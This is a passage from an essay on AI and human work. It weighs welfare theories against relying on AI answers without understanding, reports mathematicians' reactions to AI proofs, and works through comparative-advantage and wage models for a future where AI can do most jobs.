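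Tastes can also adapt. After two years of delegating, the consultant may no longer care about writing. Delegating everything is then her best choice given her current preferences, and an economist who judges her welfare by those preferences will find no loss. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such cases to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. But the consultant may instead have discovered that she never liked writing much, and it is hard for an observer to tell which happened.

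People can adapt to good things as well. Odermatt and colleagues cite a study in which newly self-employed Germans lost their whole gain in job satisfaction within three years. In Odermatt and colleagues' own data, however, newly self-employed people keep reporting more autonomy. They kept their independence but apparently stopped getting extra satisfaction from it, so whether they were still better off depends on what well-being is.

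### A correct answer without understanding

Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective lists. Suppose a mathematician has worked for years on a conjecture, and an AI system gives her a proof that it is true. A computer has checked the proof, but she can't follow it.

Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. On this view, getting an answer from an AI is as good for a person as understanding it herself, if she is equally happy in the long run. Even a false feeling of understanding benefits her for as long as it lasts. Robert Nozick argued against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do certain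 things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine. Roughly half of those who were told nothing about their real lives preferred to stay, so some of the reluctance to plug in may come from attachment to the life one already has.

On a desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The AI's proof satisfies any desire she had to know whether the conjecture was true, but it makes it impossible for her to fulfill any desire to be the first to prove it. Many desire theorists count only the desires she would have if she were well informed. This addresses misjudgment but does less to address adaptation, since she could know all the facts and still have stopped caring.

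Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists often include knowledge, achievement and friendship. The consultant's loss when she stops caring about her skill is clearest on this view. The formula u(c, s) still fits, but the weight on s no longer comes from her choices. Nobody has time to understand everything, and putting understanding on the list doesn't settle how much of it to give up for other goods.

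Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a result, where competence includes knowing enough about how one's efforts produce it. On this account, a mathematician who merely receives a proof from an AI achieves nothing. Because Bradford measures difficulty by effort, proving a theorem unaided remains as great an achievement after a machine can do it in minutes. Awkwardly, this also means that making a task needlessly difficult can add to its value. People may also achieve more with AI if they use it to attempt something harder.

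Others have argued for the value of understanding in particular. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way, so it is puzzling that people prize knowledge more. Jonathan Kvanvig (2003) concluded that knowledge has no special value beyond that of its parts, but that understanding does, because it involves grasping how pieces of information fit together. Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding is valuable because people achieve it through their own cognitive ability, whereas they can come to know something just by being told. A child who hears that faulty wiring burned the house down may know why it burned, but he doesn't understand why if he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

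Like the child, the mathematician has a true belief and probably knowledge, but not understanding. But neither Kvanvig nor Pritchard requires her to find the proof herself. If the AI explains it and she grasps the explanation, she understands why the conjecture is true. Their arguments therefore count against accepting bare answers and in favour of using AI as a teacher. On Bradford's account, she would still lack the achievement of proving it.

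A sceptic can reply that understanding matters only as a means, for example to checking answers or deciding what to ask next. On this view, a correct answer is worth just as much without understanding if someone or something else can do those jobs. In the formula, s would disappear from u and count only through its effect on later consumption. The mathematician Henry Cohn thinks that understanding is part of what makes life meaningful, but he also argues that nobody can separate it from usefulness. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This is a good argument as long as people have to choose the questions, but it would weaken if AI could reliably tell them when they were asking the wrong one, as a good consultant does.

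### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

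The signatories explain that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The work produced both answers and understanding, much as bookkeeping also gives an accountant an eye for suspicious transactions. AI can supply the answer alone, and the signatories fear that a large number of such answers will crowd out the slower work of understanding them.

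In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two senses of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step, and OpenAI supplied one. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. Until recently, nobody could produce a very long logical proof without first having such ideas. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has given an answer but not yet a solution. They also reject the suggestion that mathematicians should keep playing, as chess players do, because mathematics was never only a game of solving problems.

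The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. He writes that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. The declaration's position is in one way more hopeful, because mathematicians whose goal is understanding still have plenty to do after AI produces an answer, while those who mainly want to solve problems may find that AI solves them first.

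Gowers has also lost the practical reason for trying to understand how people find proofs. His group in Cambridge studied this in order to teach computers to do the same, but language models then learned to prove interesting theorems without the group’s insights. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that he still finds the study valuable. If its value were purely instrumental, the study would have lost much of its point.

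Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for one person to absorb, and he thinks many people together could interpret what AI produces. That might preserve understanding for the profession, but each member would have only a part of it. Peter Scholze, who signed the declaration, prefers to think through his own ideas without AI. In an endorsement of another declaration, reprinted in *End of Civilization News*, he compares mathematical ideas to children, whom he also wouldn't want AI to educate.

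This way of working is easier for a medallist than for a student looking for a first job, who has to compete with people who delegate. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, urges mathematicians to focus on how they hire, publish and train students, since they have far more control over these than over AI companies. He is less gloomy than many of his colleagues. Even if AI solved every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking different areas of mathematics, he thinks number theory would continue, as chemistry did after the periodic table. But if universities hire whoever has the most theorems, young mathematicians will have little time to understand any of them. Hiring committees could change that by giving as much credit for explaining a result as for being the first to prove it.

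## What happens when human comparative advantage narrows

Better hiring rules will help young mathematicians only if universities still want to hire them. The seventh premise of the argument for delegation is that people keep something worth trading. People will almost always have a comparative advantage in something, but that advantage can become less useful as AI improves.

People who say human comparative advantage is narrowing may mean that it covers fewer tasks, which needn't make anyone poorer. A dentist whose software takes over the billing has fewer tasks but can treat more patients. They may instead mean that the relative costs of people and AI are converging, so both sides gain less from trade. Or they may mean that people keep the same advantage but earn less from it. Suppose someone handles four meetings an hour and each meeting sells for 1.5 analyses, so an hour of work buys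 6 analyses. If thousands of former translators start handling meetings too and the price drops to 0.6, the same hour of work buys only 2.4.

### When the advantage changes sides

In the earlier example, a person could write 2 analyses or handle 4 meetings in an hour, while a unit of compute could write 20 analyses or handle 10 meetings. Suppose AI now gets better at meetings but not at analyses, and the person has meanwhile stopped writing analyses.

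| AI's meetings per unit of compute | Analyses she can write in an hour | Price of a meeting, in analyses | Analyses an hour of her meetings buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.33 | 1 to 1.33 |

When AI reaches 40 meetings an hour, it gives up 2 meetings for each analysis, the same as she does, so there is no gain from trade. At 60, it gives up 3 meetings for each analysis. If she can still write 2 analyses an hour, she gives up only 2 meetings for each, so her comparative advantage has switched to analyses, the task she handed over earlier.

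If disuse has cut her skill to 1 analysis an hour, she gives up 4 meetings for each one she writes, so she is better off staying in meetings. She can trade an hour of meetings for between 1 and 1.33 analyses, fewer than the 2 she could once write in that time unaided. Even if practice had raised her from 4 meetings an hour to 5, she could get at most 1.67.

The theorem still holds, because she does at least as well by trading as she could now do alone. But it doesn't show that she does as well as she would have if she had kept writing. Her loss doesn't prove that she was wrong to delegate. At the original rate of one analysis per meeting, trade gained her one analysis an hour. Now, if she keeps 2 meetings, she can trade the other 2 for at most two thirds of an analysis, a third less than if she had never used AI and had kept her skill. At that rate, one year of the earlier gain makes up for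 three years of the later loss.

The example depends on AI improving faster at one task than at the other. It also assumes that she didn't see the change coming, can't relearn quickly and has nothing else to sell. Most people could sell many other things, so they are less likely to lose every gain from trade at once. Samuelson made a similar point about countries in 2004, showing that China could eliminate America's gains from trade by becoming productive enough at making what America exports.

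### Pay when AI can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, an economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all economically useful work. Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace a person at any task and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In the model, markets are competitive, and doubling both compute and labour doubles output.

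He distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs more and more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts, literature and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary. In the long run AI does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work stays entirely human.

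This is compatible with Ricardo's principle, which, as Restrepo points out, doesn't require both sides to specialize. If people specialized in some of the bottlenecks and left the rest to AI, their capacity would limit output. Suppose every project needs one analysis and one meeting, and people can handle 1,000 meetings a day. Even if AI can write a million analyses a day, the economy will complete only 1,000 projects a day unless AI handles meetings too. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country makes both goods and its own costs set the price, which benefits the small country. In the table, this would put the person at the top of each range, with 8 analyses an hour in the first row and 1.33 in the last.

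For workers who compete with AI in bottleneck work, pay approaches the value of the compute that could replace them:

wage = A × CEU.

Where AI does the same work as people, the hourly wage is A × CEU. A is what one more unit of compute adds to output, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to match an hour of the worker's most computationally demanding work. If that takes 50 units and each unit adds $1, she earns $50 an hour. No firm would pay her more, because it could use compute instead, and competing firms would bid up any lower wage. People whose work is not automated earn less than automating it would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it.

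Labour's share of income therefore shrinks even if nobody's pay falls. With a million such workers and 50 million units of compute, output is $100 million an hour and workers receive half. With 950 million units, output is $1 billion an hour and workers receive 5 percent, though each still earns $50. By Restrepo's figures, all human brains together perform fewer than 10²⁸ operations a second, while the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴, which would reduce labour's share to practically zero.

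Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose that 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before it. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If that were more than they add to output in the AI economy, then in a competitive market they would already have moved there. This argument extends to a workforce the theorem's assumption that either party can decline a trade.

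The guarantee applies to total wages, so some workers can still lose. It also starts from an economy with no compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that workers might not gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if something besides compute and skill is scarce, such as land or energy, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and argues that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and rents would still rise. But that sum could rise while wages fall, leaving tenants with lower pay and higher rent.

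The people in the zone must also remember how to work without AI. Restrepo treats skills as fixed, but if years of delegating halved what people could produce unaided, the minimum his argument guarantees would halve too. Premise 7 therefore relies partly on premise 3, that people's abilities don't depend on who does the work.

In the most aggressive scenario in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), AI can do everything within five years and the economy grows ten times as fast as it otherwise would, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. Wages can recover if capital accumulates fast enough to make labour scarce again. But if inputs such as minerals are fixed, growth eventually stops and wages collapse. Slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing share of output.

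### Horses and the cost of living

A positive wage may still be too low to live on. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 percent from its peak by 1960, and concludes that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment among people.

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons why people differ from horses. First, engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so there was almost no difference in relative costs to exploit. AI's lead over people varies much more. It might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. He notes that even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other. Second, people can use new technology to produce more, whereas horses couldn't drive tractors. Third, people own AI, so they can spend what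 it earns on things other people make.

Tabarrok doesn't think these reasons amount to a proof. People could produce more and still earn less if the price of their output fell even faster. He would worry if AI's intelligence stalled while robots improved rapidly, because AI's lead would then become more uniform across tasks. In the example, AI's lead became fully uniform when it reached 40 meetings. It was then ten times as productive as the person at both tasks, so she gained nothing from trade.

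A critic in the LessWrong discussion *What about the horses* objects that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while producing a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. People would need a large enough advantage to cover that difference. Adults whose upbringing is already paid for need only earn enough to live, so the objection applies to their children rather than to them. Spread over a 40-year career, $300,000 is $7,500 a year before interest.

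People also take up land. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *why comparative advantage does not help horses*, observes that Ricardo's law didn't guarantee that Europeans would trade with Native Americans and leave them their land. Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the value of one more unit of compute falls as compute expands. In Restrepo's model it doesn't, because more compute can keep raising output without any other input becoming scarce. If land or energy does become scarce, each new data centre adds less to output, so wages fall while food and housing become more expensive.

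Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour for an eight-hour day and needs $100 a day to live on. If the value of compute falls by 90 percent and her pay falls with it, she earns $32 a day, which is enough only if her living costs fall by more than two thirds. A commenter on *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* suggests that the outcome depends on whether wages or the prices of necessities fall faster, which can't be determined from Ricardo's theorem.

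### Employed but worse off

That essay, from February 2026, is a reply to the writer David Oks, who had argued that ordinary people don't have to worry about AI taking their jobs. Oks thinks a worker is safe as long as a person and AI together produce more than AI alone. He expects this advantage to last because human bottlenecks slow down every organization. He also thinks people will want far more of whatever AI makes cheap.

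The reply accepts much of this but denies that it protects ordinary people, who can keep their jobs while losing pay and bargaining power. It cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers since late 2022. Employment among experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. As with the other figures on junior hiring, AI may not be the only cause.

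Oks's argument about demand works better for some jobs than for others. If AI lets one person do the work of five and customers buy three times as much, two jobs in five disappear. Customers might well want more than five times as much software. But they don't need five times as many tax returns, and the reply names tax preparation and legal document review as markets where demand is limited.

### What people may go on doing

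New kinds of work have replaced old ones before. Noah Smith notes on Noahpinion that nobody was a digital media marketer or a dance therapist in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. According to the reply to Oks, people who left farms and factories generally moved into more cognitive work, which AI can now do too. A new task helps people only if they have a comparative advantage in it, and AI might be able to do it as soon as it appears.

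People may keep physical work for longer than cognitive work. Moving around and handling objects is easy for people but can take enormous amounts of computation, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model and finds that people can keep essential physical tasks for a long time, which keeps labour's share of income above zero. People keep these tasks permanently only if compute stops growing or machines can never do them. An analyst who retrained as an electrician would still have something to trade, but she would get even less practice at checking AI's analyses.

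Some customers will want a person no matter what AI can do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since people watch sport for the human struggle. Restrepo thinks enough compute can usually make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, never tired and had the skills of the world's best therapists. If someone would, no amount of compute can replace the human therapist, and Restrepo's ceiling on wages doesn't apply to that work. But millions of people can watch the same few athletes, so a strong preference for human performers needn't create many jobs. Therapy and hairdressing are more promising sources of jobs, because each customer takes up some of a worker's time.

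Clients may also want somebody to take responsibility. An engineer who signs off a bridge can lose her licence if it falls down, and the law could keep requiring her signature even if AI made fewer mistakes. But if she can't check the design, she is mainly there to take the blame, and an AI company could offer clients a financial guarantee instead.

Someone also has to decide what AI should work on and notice when it strays from that task. This may be the most valuable cognitive work left to people, and some evidence indicates how much of it AI companies still need.

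### Late 2026

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by autumn 2025, and has since reached three quarters, with human developers reviewing the results. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI hasn't significantly accelerated AI research and development as a whole, and that people are still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

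So people at Google write much less of the code but are still involved in most changes to it. This fits the idea that their advantage has moved from writing to steering, but the figure doesn't measure how much of their time each change takes. If a change that once took a day now takes ten minutes of guidance, Google may need far fewer people to make the same number of changes. Google may also be keeping people involved, out of caution, in changes that AI could make alone.

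The human part may soon shrink further. In late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company were still pasting short snippets from chatbots into their code between 2023 and 2025, but the coding agents that followed could write entire files.

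In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks whose results can be verified and how well it does open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will determine how fast it changes society. If they are right, people will keep an advantage mainly in work that is hard to check.

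*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an economic reason to expect the same. In its analysis, whether AI replaces people depends on how easily their work can be measured, regardless of the skill it takes. Pay for easily measured work falls towards the cost of compute, while pay for the rest rises with the economy. This premium collapses as soon as somebody finds a way to measure the work. It may also be hard to earn, because clients who can't judge the work can't tell whether a person does it better than AI.

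Mathematics takes great skill, but computers can now check many of its proofs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70 percent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, so they might have been more pessimistic a week later. The survey measures expectations, which may prove wrong, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But it suggests that years of difficult training no longer make people in the field feel secure about their careers.

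### Retraining more than once

People whose comparative advantage shifts to another task may have to learn it, and the advantage may then shift again. On Noahpinion, Smith imagines AI taking over doctors' work. Ten years later in this scenario, compute becomes so valuable elsewhere that people are again the better choice, but medical schools have mostly disappeared.

The same could happen in the example. When AI could produce 20 analyses or 60 meetings, a person with her original skills had the advantage in analyses. If AI then becomes able to produce 40 analyses, it gives up two thirds of an analysis for each meeting, and the human advantage returns to meetings. Someone who had spent a year relearning how to write analyses would have done better to stay with meetings.

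Suppose retraining costs a worker $60,000 in fees and lost pay and raises her income by $15,000 a year. She breaks even if the new skill stays valuable for four years. If AI has a one in ten chance each year of overtaking her at the skill, the skill will stay valuable for ten years on average, and her average gain will be $90,000. If the chance is one in three, the skill will stay valuable for three years on average, and her average loss will be $15,000. Faster progress in AI therefore gives people less reason to retrain, even as more of them need new work. AI tutors could help by making retraining cheaper. But in Park and colleagues' simulations, moving to a second skill helped people only while AI was still weak at that skill.

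How much warning workers get depends on what limits AI. In Restrepo's model, if the limit is compute, AI takes over each group's tasks from the least computationally demanding to the most, and wages change gradually. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms automate it as soon as somebody finds out how, and wages can drop suddenly. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than AI for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halves every year.

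Keeping up an old skill may take less time than relearning it. Suppose the person in the example could have kept her ability to write 2 analyses an hour by spending one hour in ten on them. When each meeting traded for one analysis, ten hours of meetings got her 40 analyses. Nine hours of meetings and one of writing would have given her 38, or 5 percent fewer. Once AI could handle 60 meetings, ten hours of meetings would get her at most about 13 analyses, but with the skill intact she could have written 20 in that time. She can't keep up every skill this way, so it makes most sense to practice those that take years to relearn.
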